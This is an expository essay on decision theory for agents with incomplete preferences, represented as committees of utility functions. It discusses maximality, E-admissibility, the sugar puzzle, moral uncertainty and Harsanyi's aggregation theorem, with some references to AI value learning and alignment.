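# Acting on a set of utility functions that disagree

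## One agent, several utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Textbook decision theory gives each agent exactly one such function, but many real agents fit that description badly. A person may care about both honesty and kindness without any fixed rate of exchange between them. A public body answers to people who want different things. When a machine learns its user's wishes from examples, several functions may fit the examples equally well. A set of utility functions describes such agents more accurately. We call the set a committee and each function in it a member. The agent has a preference between two options only when the members rank them the same way, but it usually has to act even when they don't.

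### Dropping the completeness axiom

Most choices have uncertain results, so decision theory ranks lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery p is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability: u(p) = Σ p(x)·u(x). A lottery with a 30% chance of something worth 10 and a 70% chance of something worth 0 has an expected utility of 3.

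In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms under which an agent's preferences over lotteries match the expected utilities of a single function. Transitivity requires that an agent that ranks lottery p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, also rank p at least as high as r. Independence requires that mixing p and q with the same third lottery in the same proportion not change the agent's preference between them. Continuity requires, roughly, that a preference that holds all along a sequence of lotteries also hold at its limit. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent rank at least one as high as the other. If it ranks each at least as high as the other, it is indifferent.

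Under that last axiom, the agent must be able to compare every pair of options, however unlike they are. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" as an idealisation, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. The economist Robert Aumann went further and found it hard to accept even as a standard for ideally rational agents. His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed the first systematic theory that does without it. Aumann looked for a single function that respects every preference the agent has. Such a function gives a completion, which is a full ranking that agrees with the agent's incomplete one wherever the agent can compare two options. (One of his theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness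 Axiom*, repaired it with stronger assumptions.) But a completion also ranks options that the agent could not compare, and nobody can tell from the function alone which rankings were added.

A set of functions avoids this. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that preferences satisfy the remaining axioms exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

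p is weakly preferred to q if and only if u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u in U.

"Weakly preferred" means ranked at least as high. Strict preference, indifference and incomparability all follow from weak preference. If every member ranks p at least as high as q and at least one ranks it higher, then p dominates q and the agent strictly prefers p. If every member gives p and q the same expected utility, the agent is indifferent between them. If some member ranks p higher and another ranks q higher, the two are incomparable.

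*Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) states the version for finitely many outcomes, where the geometric idea behind the proof is easiest to see. Each preference for p over q can be drawn as an arrow from q to p in the space of probabilities. Independence means that only an arrow's direction matters, transitivity means that arrows can be added together, and continuity means that the set of directions includes its boundary. The directions the agent counts as "no worse" therefore form a closed wedge, which is always the overlap of a collection of half-spaces. Each half-space corresponds to one utility function. If the preferences are complete, the wedge is a single half-space and one function is enough.

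*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) shows that, for lotteries with finitely many prizes each, the theorem holds when the set of outcomes is finite or countably infinite. For any uncountable set, some preferences satisfy the axioms but have no expected multi-utility representation. This exception hardly matters for an agent whose possible outcomes one could list.

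A more important limitation is that many different sets represent the same preferences. Dubra and colleagues show that adding weighted averages of the members to a set doesn't change the preferences it represents, because any ranking shared by every member is also shared by their averages. One can also multiply a member's scores by any positive constant, or add the same amount to all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a common scale for the members, which is a problem for any rule that adds their scores, and it doesn't determine how much each member should count.

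### Two members, three options

A doctor with bad news to deliver might have a committee of two utility functions, one that scores options by honesty and one that scores them by kindness. Option A is the blunt truth, option B is a comforting falsehood, and option C is a vague half-truth that scores moderately badly on both. The doctor could also toss a fair coin to choose between A and B.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 |
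|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row gives each member's expected utility, which is half of 1 plus half of 0. Member 1 ranks A above C and C above B, and member 2 ranks them in the reverse order, so no two of the three basic options are comparable.

A standard test shows that the doctor is not indifferent between A and B. Adding 0.1 to A's score on each member gives A+, at (1.1, 0.1), which scores higher than A on both. An agent indifferent between A and B would therefore prefer A+ to B, since anything better than one of two equally good things is better than the other. But the doctor does not prefer A+ to B, because B still scores higher on member 2, by 1 to 0.1. An improvement large enough to raise A's score on member 2 to at least 1 would settle the choice.

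Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and first applied it to people. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, trace versions of it back to the 1950s. Their main example, from Joseph Raz, is a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. The person judges that neither career is better, and that a slightly improved legal career still isn't better than the musical one.

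One objection is that the chooser may just not know which career is better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, considers this objection powerful and answers it with a case where ignorance seems an unlikely explanation. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and likes neither more. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first, yet still no better than the coffee. If people have authority over anything, it is over how drinks taste to them, so it is hard to see what fact the taster could be missing. The reply works well for drinks but is weaker for careers, where someone could be wrong about which life would go better, so Chang needs further arguments there. Other critics hold that "better" is merely vague in such cases, as "bald" is. Chang concludes that the coffee and the tea are comparable but "on a par", a fourth positive relation distinct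 from better, worse and equally good. The multi-utility theorem can't be used to decide between these explanations, because it represents only the fact that neither option is ranked at least as high as the other.

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) argues against incomparability altogether. In its example, an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and a slightly improved artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. In the first of two lotteries, a coin flip decides which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In the second, both people get the improved artist's life on heads and the banker's life on tails. Each person has better prospects under the second lottery, which offers the same chances with a better artist's life. Yet every possible result of the second lottery is incomparable with every possible result of the first.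 This conflicts with a principle the paper calls Negative Dominance, on which one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is at least as good as some outcome of the other.

The doctor's options contain the same conflict. Neither A nor B is at least as good as C according to both members, so Negative Dominance implies that the coin toss is not better than C. But both members assign the toss an expected utility of 0.5 and C only 0.4, so the multi-utility theorem implies that the toss is strictly preferred. Anyone who models an agent as a committee therefore has to reject Negative Dominance. Tarsney and colleagues grant that this is the most natural response for a defender of incomparability, especially one who thinks of incompleteness as indecision between several complete rankings. Rejecting the principle seems acceptable, because each member has an ordinary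 expected-utility reason to rank the toss above C, even if no single result would satisfy them both.

### Where committees come from

Some committees arise because the values are hard to compare. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if he was right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, because a utility function ranks everything in a single order. The doctor's case has the same form as one from the philosopher Isaac Levi, discussed in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), in which an agent is committed to both compassion and honesty and does not know how much of one would justify a given loss of the other. Having several values does not by itself make options incomparable, as Andersson and Hsieh point out, so Berlin's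 premise needs a separate argument.

An agent can also be unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory then supplies one utility function in the set, and the agent assigns each theory a credence, or degree of belief that it is correct.

Machine learning can produce a set of utility functions that disagree when data is limited. Developers commonly train a language model by showing people pairs of answers, asking which is better, and fitting a reward function (another term for a utility function) to their choices. Many functions may fit the same choices. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a game in which a robot learns a human's utility from such comparisons and may either act at once or defer to her. They prove that when the human is less than perfectly rational, the robot stays under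 her supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about her utility instead of relying on a single best guess. They also point out that the usual format makes the annotator pick a winner every time, even when she cannot compare the two answers. She may then pick the other one on another day, and the robot will mistake her inability to compare them for irrationality.

Finally, the agent may serve several people, each of whom supplies one of the utility functions. Economists have long worked with sets of this kind. They call one policy a Pareto improvement on another if it is worse for nobody and better for somebody, and in most pairs of policies neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues distinguish aligning a system with one person from aligning it with many, and complain that applied methods typically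 pool everyone's answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise objects that current fine-tuning treats people's preferences as homogeneous and unchanging.

The theorem's formula looks the same for all these committees, but an agent also needs to know why the members disagree. If they are rival moral theories, or rival guesses at what a person with settled preferences wants, one may be right and the others wrong. The agent can then use evidence to update its credences, and it often has reason to wait or to ask. If the members represent truly incomparable values, none is the right one, and no amount of data on how people rank A and B will reveal an exchange rate. Learning about the options may still help. In the model of *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, a closer look can reveal a version of an act that does better on both values, so the agent doesn't need to weigh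 them. If the members represent different people, none is mistaken either. Better data makes each person's utility function more precise but doesn't resolve the conflict between them, which is a question of fairness. Mixed cases are probably common, since a learned committee may contain both errors that more questions would remove and a real conflict within the person who answers.

### Eckersley's case against a single objective

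Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that for decisions about human lives, mathematical impossibility results prevent the designer of an AI system from avoiding these problems by working out the correct objective and writing it down. The results come from population ethics, the study of how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of theorems in this field, each showing that no complete ranking can satisfy a short list of conditions most people find compelling.

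The simplest one starts with a population H in which everyone is very happy. Suppose we make each of them slightly happier and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Surely this makes things no worse. Next, suppose we replace this population with an equally large one, E, in which everyone has the same very low but positive welfare, somewhat above that of the people just added. Someone who dislikes inequality should find E at least as good, provided the number added was large enough. Now suppose we raise everybody in E a little, to a level that is still very low, and call this population E+. It is better than E. But most people also believe that some very happy population is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. If H is such a population, then H is at least as good as E+, and the four comparisons together imply that H is better than itself.

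Eckersley considers several responses to the conflict. Learning the objective from human feedback fails if the learner's output is still a complete ranking, because the people giving the feedback share the conflicting intuitions. Trading the considerations off by a formula also fails. For instance, he notes that a fixed exchange rate between total and average wellbeing makes no conceptual sense, and that one will far outweigh the other once the population grows enough. Some philosophers give up one of the conditions, but he thinks it irresponsible to build such a choice into a powerful system while there is so little agreement on which condition to give up. He recommends that the system's objective itself represent the uncertainty.

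He works out two forms of this, which match the division between committees with no right member and committees with one. In the first, the objective is a partial order that leaves some pairs incomparable, as when a person is torn. He proves that at least two links in the chain must then be left open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it by transitivity. In the second, there may be a correct complete ranking that nobody knows, and the system assigns a probability to each comparison. For a cycle of n links, every assignment gives at least one condition a probability of at least 1/n of being violated. The chain from H back to H has four links, so at least one condition must have at least a 25% chance of being violated.

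The theorems hold, but they support a weaker claim than Eckersley's subtitle, "your AGI should not have a utility function". They show that a set of intuitions is inconsistent, which may only mean that at least one of them is mistaken. Someone who accepts that a vast population of barely good lives is better than a small happy one can rank every population by total wellbeing without contradiction. So the argument gives a strong reason to be unsure which ranking is correct, and a weaker reason to think that none is. The difference may not matter much to a designer at first, since neither conclusion supports giving a system one exact objective today.

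Eckersley also concedes that uncertainty makes it harder to know what to do. An agent with two incomparable options could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, treat the two as equally good, or do research to try to break the tie. He calls none of these ideal and expects the workable ones to vary by application.

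## Ruling out only what is beaten: maximality and E-admissibility

An agent that can't rank all its options can still rule out some of them. If every member of the committee prefers X to Y, the agent shouldn't choose Y while X is available, however the members are weighted. Two rules build on this idea. Each takes the available options and returns the ones the agent may choose, often more than one.

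Maximality permits every option that no other available option dominates. If S is the set of available options, the rule permits

M(S) = {x in S : no y in S dominates x}.

E-admissibility, which comes from Isaac Levi, is stricter. (The "E" stands for "expectation".) An option passes only if it has the highest score, or ties for it, on at least one weighting of the members. With two members, the first gets a weight w between 0 and 1 and the second gets 1 − w, so the rule permits

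E(S) = {x in S : for some w, no y in S has a higher value of w·u₁(y) + (1 − w)·u₂(y) than x has}.

The doctor's options A, B and C score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). No two are comparable, so maximality permits all three. With weight w on the first score and 1 − w on the second, A's weighted score is w, B's is 1 − w, and C's is always 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is at least 0.5, so C never comes first and E-admissibility excludes it.

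C outscores each rival at some weights, A when w is below 0.4 and B when w is above 0.6, but it never outscores both at the same weight. Ryan Doody gives an everyday version in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*. A diner who cares about taste and health is choosing between apple pie, a bowl of blueberries, and a cantaloupe cake that is slightly tastier than the blueberries and slightly healthier than the pie. The cake is a reasonable choice against either rival alone, but it may not be the best of the three under any acceptable way of trading taste against health.

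An option that is best on some weighting can't score lower than a rival on every member, so E-admissible options are normally maximal too, though ties can create exceptions. For example, an option at (1, −1) ties with A when all the weight is on member 1, even though A dominates it. Requiring every weight to be above zero rules out these cases.

If C's score rises to 0.7 on both members, C beats A and B at equal weights, 0.7 to 0.5, and is best for any w between 0.3 and 0.7. Yet neither member ranks it first. If only the members counted, and not their averages, the rule would exclude a compromise that gives each member 70% of what its favourite would. The agent's preferences can't settle which reading is right, because adding averages to a committee leaves those preferences unchanged. What the committee represents gives some guidance. If the members are rival theories, one of which is correct,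 a weighting divides the agent's credence among them, and it would be odd to allow only certainty in one theory. If the members are different people, an average may be a view that nobody holds, and counting it needs a separate defence.

E-admissibility needs no normalisation as long as it allows every weight from 0 to 1. Multiplying member 2's scores by ten changes the weights at which a given option is best, but the same options are still best at some weight in that range.

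### When the agent can also toss a coin

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) compares the two rules for an agent with one utility function and a set of probability functions. Its opening example uses the same numbers as the doctor's case. One bet pays 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, another pays the reverse, and a third pays 0.4 either way. The agent's probability for the first state may lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Maximality permits all three bets, while E-admissibility permits only the first two. A worst-case rule picks only the third bet, because its expected value is always 0.4 and the others' can drop to 0.25.

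The disagreement between maximality and E-admissibility disappears if the agent can toss a coin between the first two bets. The toss has an expected value of 0.5 at every probability, so it beats the constant bet, and maximality now excludes that bet too. Schervish and colleagues prove a general version for sets of probabilities that are convex (containing every average of their elements) and closed (including their boundary). If an option isn't best at any probability in such a set, then some mixture of options that are each best at some probability in the set beats it at every probability in the set. So if all mixtures are available, the two rules permit the same options. Schervish and colleagues credit this result to the statistician Peter Walley and extend it to open sets, provided that the options are a finite list and its mixtures.

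Plotting the doctor's options with member 1's score on the horizontal axis and member 2's on the vertical shows why. The lotteries between A and B fill the straight line on which the two scores add up to 1. C's scores add up to 0.8, so C lies below the line, and some point on the line is higher on both scores. After the improvement, C's scores add up to 1.4, so C lies above the line and no lottery between A and B beats it.

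The two rules can also disagree when the set of probabilities is convex but neither closed nor open. In one of the paper's examples with three states, an act g ties for best only along one stretch of the boundary, which the agent's set leaves out. E-admissibility therefore rules out g. But no single mixture of the other two acts beats g at every probability in the set, so maximality permits g even when all mixtures are available. Adding one of the missing boundary points makes g E-admissible but doesn't change what maximality permits. The paper concludes that E-admissibility can't in general be reduced to comparing options in pairs.

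For a finite committee, the algebra is identical if members replace states, weights replace probabilities, and a member's score replaces the payoff in a state. The weights from 0 to 1 form a closed convex set, so the boundary case doesn't arise. Apart from ties, maximality and E-admissibility give the same answer for a doctor who is willing to toss a coin.

Some of the original setting doesn't transfer to the committee. Payoffs in different states share one utility scale, but the members' scores don't, so a restriction like "between 0.25 and 0.75" is meaningless until someone normalises the scores. Schervish and colleagues also assumed a single utility function because convexity is uncontroversial in that case. They note that theorists dispute convexity when the utility function is indeterminate, as it is for the committee. A mixture must also be a real option. Some people object to deciding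 certain matters by lot, and for them a coin toss between A and B has a drawback that the members' scores for A and B don't reflect.

The paper also shows that if an agent following either rule would have to accept each of several bets over no bet at all, the bets can't add up to a sure loss. If their total were negative in every state, it would have a negative expected value at any probability in the set. At least one of the bets would then have a negative expected value too, so the agent wouldn't have had to accept it. This modest guarantee covers bets that the agent holds together, and leaves open what happens when it swaps one option for another over time.

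### Picking one

Both rules usually leave several options, and the agent still has to act. It could pick at random, but a random pick is itself a lottery, which can be worse than an alternative under every member. A doctor who follows maximality and picks evenly among A, B and C gets an expected utility of about 0.47 under each member, while a coin toss between A and B would get 0.5. The same problem arises under E-admissibility. With C raised to 0.7, the rule permits all three options, but an even pick among them gets about 0.57 under each member, less than choosing C outright. An agent that intends to randomise should therefore include its own lotteries among the options when it applies either rule.

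Levi's theory applies E-admissibility first and then further tests, including one he called security, which compares the options' worst results. Adapted to the doctor's committee, security would compare the lowest scores of A and B, which tie at 0. If the blunt truth scored 0.1 on kindness instead of 0, A would win. C has a higher lowest score, 0.4, and would win if security came first, but E-admissibility has already ruled it out.

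The agent can instead keep what it has unless another option dominates it. A doctor choosing between a blunt letter and a comforting one would send whichever was already drafted. The choice then depends on what the agent happened to start with, but the rule protects it from some sequences of swaps that would leave it worse off. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* uses a puzzle about a series of holiday choices to argue that agents with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time, and suggests that the link between what an agent prefers and what it may choose is subtler than theorists usually assume.

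A more serious worry is that a large committee will permit nearly every option. Suppose there are twenty options and each member ranks them independently at random. With two members, maximality leaves between three and four options on average. With ten members, a given option has a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating another on all ten rankings, so the rule excludes fewer than one option on average. A single contrary member can weaken the rule even more. If the committee contains both u and −u, no option can dominate another unless u scores them equally.

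Real committees are not random, though. Reward functions fitted to the same human answers will agree about most of the comparisons people made, and both of the doctor's members would put a cruel lie last. The options that every member dislikes are often the ones most worth excluding. Ruling out only dominated options can still guide a machine. In *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025) build strategies for an agent with incomplete preferences facing an opponent with opposite preferences. These strategies secure a non-dominated outcome with probability one, and the paper illustrates the method with a delivery drone.

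The permissiveness is also accurate in a sense, since a rule that picked between A and B would be adding something that the agent's values don't contain. A narrower answer requires more information, such as limits on the weights. If w must lie between 0.25 and 0.75, an option at (0.9, 0.5) beats A on every weighting, though the two are incomparable when all weights are allowed. But those limits require a common scale. So the rules aren't wrong to permit so much, but that doesn't make them more useful. An agent with a large and varied committee will settle most of its decisions by whatever method it uses to pick among the permitted options, so that method deserves as much scrutiny as the rule.

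### The sugar puzzle

Both rules assume that when every member assigns one lottery a higher expected utility than another, the agent should choose it. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, found a case that puts pressure on this. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets prize A and which gets prize B, then adds a small bonus to one of the boxes. The agent knows which box has the bonus but not which has A. Using the doctor's scores for the prizes, and a bonus worth 0.1 to each member, the choice looks like this:

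| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Box with the bonus | A+ (1.1, 0.1) | B+ (0.1, 1.1) |
| Other box | B (0, 1) | A (1, 0) |

Each member assigns the bonus box an expected utility of 0.6 and the other box 0.5. The bonus box dominates, so maximality and E-admissibility both require the agent to take it. But the agent is choosing between A+ and B if the coin landed heads, and between B+ and A if it landed tails. Both pairs are incomparable, so the agent can be certain that it doesn't prefer what is in the bonus box to what is in the other one.

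Hare gave arguments on both sides. In favour of letting the agent take either box, it would have no preference if it could look inside, and it seems reasonable to defer to what one would think with more information. Against this, the bonus is a reason to take the box that has it, and the agent knows of no reason to take the other. Hare also considered a simpler game with one box, where the coin decides whether it holds A or B and the agent may take it with or without the bonus. Refusing the bonus there would be silly. Yet the agent's chances of getting each prize are the same as in the game with two boxes, so if only chances and prizes matter, it should take the bonus in both.

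Hare cautiously sided with taking the bonus. His theory, prospectism, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility on some completion of the agent's preferences. This amounts to E-admissibility when the set of utility functions contains every completion. Doody notes that Levi's rule and the economists' standard models with sets of utility functions give the same verdict.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue that an agent may take either box. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits any action whose result in every possible state is no worse than the result of any alternative. Incomparable results count as no worse than each other, so the principle permits taking either box. They present Competitiveness as closely related to the uncontroversial rule that one should take an option that does at least as well in every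 state and better in some.

Doody answers that the resemblance is superficial. Two options that are each at least as good as the other in every state are tied in every state, so there can be no reason to favour one. But if each is merely no worse than the other, they may be incomparable in every state, and there may still be more reason to choose one than the other.

Bales and colleagues also attack Hare's arguments for the bonus. In one of their examples, a person who has lost everything in a fire chooses between two boxes, each of which may hold a voucher for a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. The right-hand box always contains an extra dollar. If a coin lands heads, each box also contains a suit.

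| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | Suit-shop voucher, suit and dollar | Casual-shop voucher and dollar |
| Left-hand box | Casual-shop voucher and suit | Suit-shop voucher |

The person badly wants the casual voucher together with the suit, and only the left-hand box can provide both. But each item taken separately is equally likely with either box, except for the dollar, so someone who counted reasons item by item would take the dollar and give up the chance of getting both. This is a good objection to arguing from separate reasons, but it doesn't affect the committee's verdict, because members score whole outcomes. If they all score the voucher and suit together far above everything else, they will all favour the left-hand box.

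Another objection replaces the coin with a die. Suppose the bonus box holds A with a probability of one in six and B otherwise, with the remaining prize in the other box. Member 1 now prefers the other box, member 2 prefers the bonus box, and the committee permits either. On the scores above, the committee requires the bonus only if the chance that A is in the bonus box lies between 45% and 55%. In the game with one box, the agent should take the bonus at any odds. Bales and colleagues find it suspicious that prospectism depends on such a fine balance. The mismatch has a natural explanation. As the odds move away from even, choosing a box becomes more like choosing between A and B, which the agent can't compare.

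Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, gives perhaps the most intuitive defence of the freedom to choose. In her example, a donor is about to drive cash to one of two charities whose work is on a par. One is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would welcome a lift. Every value function assigns driving east the higher expected value. Yet the donor knows that going east won't turn out better than going west, because a lift is too small a benefit to settle a choice between the charities.

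Schoenfield treats expected value as only a tool for getting actual value under uncertainty. She says a theory has an "expected-value fetish" if it requires a choice that the agent is certain will bring no improvement. She accepts that many people feel the donor should help the traveller, and suggests that driving west might show poor character without being impermissible. She adds that the feeling may be a habit carried over from ordinary cases, where one result might be better or the two might be equal.

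### Later arguments for taking the bonus

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject both the appeal to a better-informed self and the charge of fetishism. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse. The agent knows that it will prefer one gamble to the other once it sees the coin, but it should still be indifferent now. So an agent can't always adopt the attitude it knows it would have with full information, and anyone who thinks it should do so when that attitude is a lack of preference has to explain why.

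They also think Schoenfield misdescribes caring about outcomes. Suppose A is a career as a lawyer, B is a career as a poet, and the bonus is one dollar of salary. Law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. Across the two sides of the coin, fulfilment cancels out exactly, while money favours the bonus. Someone who takes the bonus is responding to the things that make outcomes good. They argue that insisting that no outcome is better overall makes a fetish of the overall ranking.

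Bales and colleagues also find a stronger principle plausible, on which the agent must choose an option that is never worse than its rivals and sometimes better. Francis and Gustafsson show that it leads in a circle. Take three gambles on three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 is better than G2 in the first state and incomparable with it in the other two, so the principle favours G1. By the same reasoning it favours G2 over G3, and G3 over G1. This argument does not refute the weaker principle, which only makes such choices permissible.

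Francis and Gustafsson give a direct proof against the weaker principle, using transitivity and the sure-thing principle. According to the sure-thing principle, a state in which two gambles give the same result makes no difference to which gamble is better. They add a third outcome, such as eating poison, that is worse in every respect than eating an apple or an orange. The agent should be indifferent between "apple on heads, poison on tails" and the reverse, since apples and poison are perfectly comparable. The same goes for the orange and the poison. By swapping outcomes between pairs of states, they show that the agent must then also be indifferent between "apple on heads, orange on tails" and the reverse, and so between the other box and a version of it with the fruits swapped. The bonus box is better than the swapped version on both heads and tails, so by transitivity it is also better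 than the other box. Defenders of free choice can still reject the sure-thing principle, which has critics on other grounds, but that is a lot to give up just to be allowed to refuse a small bonus.

In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody shows that taking the bonus also has a drawback. The prizes are a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and the bonus is $20. The agent can pay $2.50 to be sure of getting the bonus box. Or it can roll a die, getting the other box on a one and the bonus box for free on any other roll. For an agent that values money linearly, paying is better on average, because rolling carries a one-in-six chance of losing the $20, an expected loss of about $3.33. So the committee's rules require the agent to pay. Yet an agent that rolls the die does better on five rolls out of six, and on the sixth it gets a holiday that is no worse than the one it would have paid for.

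Doody finds it hard to see how anyone could be rationally required to pay, and proves that the permission to use the die conflicts with several other attractive principles. These include transitivity, dominance and a balance principle, under which an agent should be indifferent between two options if they are comparable in every state and their probability-weighted advantages are equal. He sees two promising ways out, denying the permission or denying transitivity, and says that anyone who denies the permission must explain why it seems right.

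Buying insurance is partly analogous, because the buyer also expects to end up slightly worse off in most cases in exchange for avoiding a rare loss. But someone whose uninsured house burns down would prefer to have been insured, while the agent who rolls a one gets a prize that it doesn't rank below the alternative.

Perhaps the strongest argument against choosing state by state comes from Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*. His character Mira likes both marbles and matchsticks and values each linearly, but can't always weigh one against the other. She can choose between two gambles on the same coin. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, for an average of nothing. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails, for an average gain of one marble. Each gamble is easy to value alone because it involves only one kind of object,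 and the second is clearly worth more. But on each side of the coin the two results are incomparable, so a principle like Competitiveness strangely permits her to take the first.

An agent can take the bonus and still doubt the committee model. The bonus box offers A+, which is better than the A that the other box might hold, so taking the bonus doesn't violate Negative Dominance, the principle that counts against preferring the doctor's coin toss to C. Tarsney and colleagues stress that a principle that compares results within each state conflicts with stochastic dominance, under which an agent should prefer the lottery with better chances of good outcomes. Negative Dominance avoids this conflict because it compares every possible result of one lottery with every possible result of the other. Someone who sides with Hare about the boxes can therefore consistently deny that the toss is better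 than C.

Lederman is sympathetic to that denial. Mira is offered two trades. In one she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and in the other she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She prefers neither trade to what she has. But a coin toss between them gains her one of each on average, so on the committee model she must prefer the toss to what she has, just as the doctor must prefer a toss to C, even though she doesn't value coin tosses in themselves. Lederman calls such a preference "bizarre", but he proves that she can avoid it only by giving up Independence or her linear way of valuing each object. He outlines a consistent theory without Independence, but isn't sure that it is correct either.

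E-admissibility softens the puzzle, as Lederman recognises. If a matchstick is worth a and a marble is worth b, both positive, the trades are worth 4a − 2b and 4b − 2a. These add up to 2a + 2b, so at least one of them is positive. Keeping what she has is therefore never the best of Mira's three options, and E-admissibility excludes it even when she has no coin to toss. Lederman finds this implausible, because the rule permits her to keep what she has when she faces either trade alone. The doctor's half-truth C is in the same position. But any weighting of honesty and kindness that ranks C above the blunt truth also ranks the comforting falsehood above C, so a doctor who has all three options can't defend C on any weighting. Maximality permits C when these are the only options, but not when the doctor can also toss a coin between A and B. The two rules always agree about C for a doctor who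 always has a coin and doesn't object to using it.

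## Adding the members up with weights

An agent that wants a definite answer can give each member a weight, multiply the member's score for an option by that weight, and add up the results. With two members the total is

W(x) = w₁·u₁(x) + w₂·u₂(x),

and the agent chooses the option with the highest total. E-admissibility permits whatever wins on at least one weighting, whereas a weighted sum commits the agent to a single weighting in advance. At equal weights, the doctor's blunt truth A and comforting falsehood B tie at 0.5, ahead of the half-truth C at 0.4, and any extra weight on honesty or kindness breaks the tie.

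When the members are rival moral theories, the natural weights are the agent's credences in them. Philosophers call the resulting rule maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is correct. MEC multiplies the option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory and adds up the results, just as expected utility theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability.

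*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) rests much of its defence of MEC on this analogy. In one example, Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether her doubt is empirical, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what it takes to be a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have reason to spend a lot on finding out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which seems bizarre. Probabilities can also apply to truths that couldn't have been otherwise. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should be willing to pay 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7. So even if moral truths, unlike the weather, couldn't have been otherwise, it can still make sense to assign them probabilities.

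MEC also explains why a compromise can be the right choice. Rebecca, another of the book's characters, is evenly split between thinking that a good life is a pleasant one and thinking that it is one of self-realisation. She can have a life devoted to pleasure, a life devoted to self-realisation, or a life with nearly the maximum of both. The mixed life seems the obvious choice, even though neither theory ranks it first. If the three lives score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.95) on the two theories, their weighted totals at equal credence are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.95.

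### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave weighted sums a different justification, for a society instead of a single agent. Suppose that every individual has complete preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that society's preferences do too. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that society's utility function must then have the form

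u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where the θs are weights and γ is a constant that affects no choice. So far some weights could be negative. If society must also rank p at least as high as q whenever everyone does, non-negative weights are enough.

If two lotteries give every individual the same expected utility, society must be indifferent between them, so society's expected utility depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. An even mixture of two lotteries averages each individual's expected utility, and it must also average society's. The only functions that always preserve averages are weighted sums plus a constant, so society's expected utility must take that form.

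In the doctor's case, the theorem rules out any complete ranking that puts C above both A and B. The coin toss is a mixture of A and B, so by Independence such a ranking would also put C above the toss. But both members rank the toss above C, so an overall ranking that respects their agreement can't put C above it.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many different overall rankings satisfy conditions like Harsanyi's, and that they can prescribe different choices. An agent that already has an overall ranking can derive the weights from it, but this doesn't help an agent that wants to use the weights to find a ranking.

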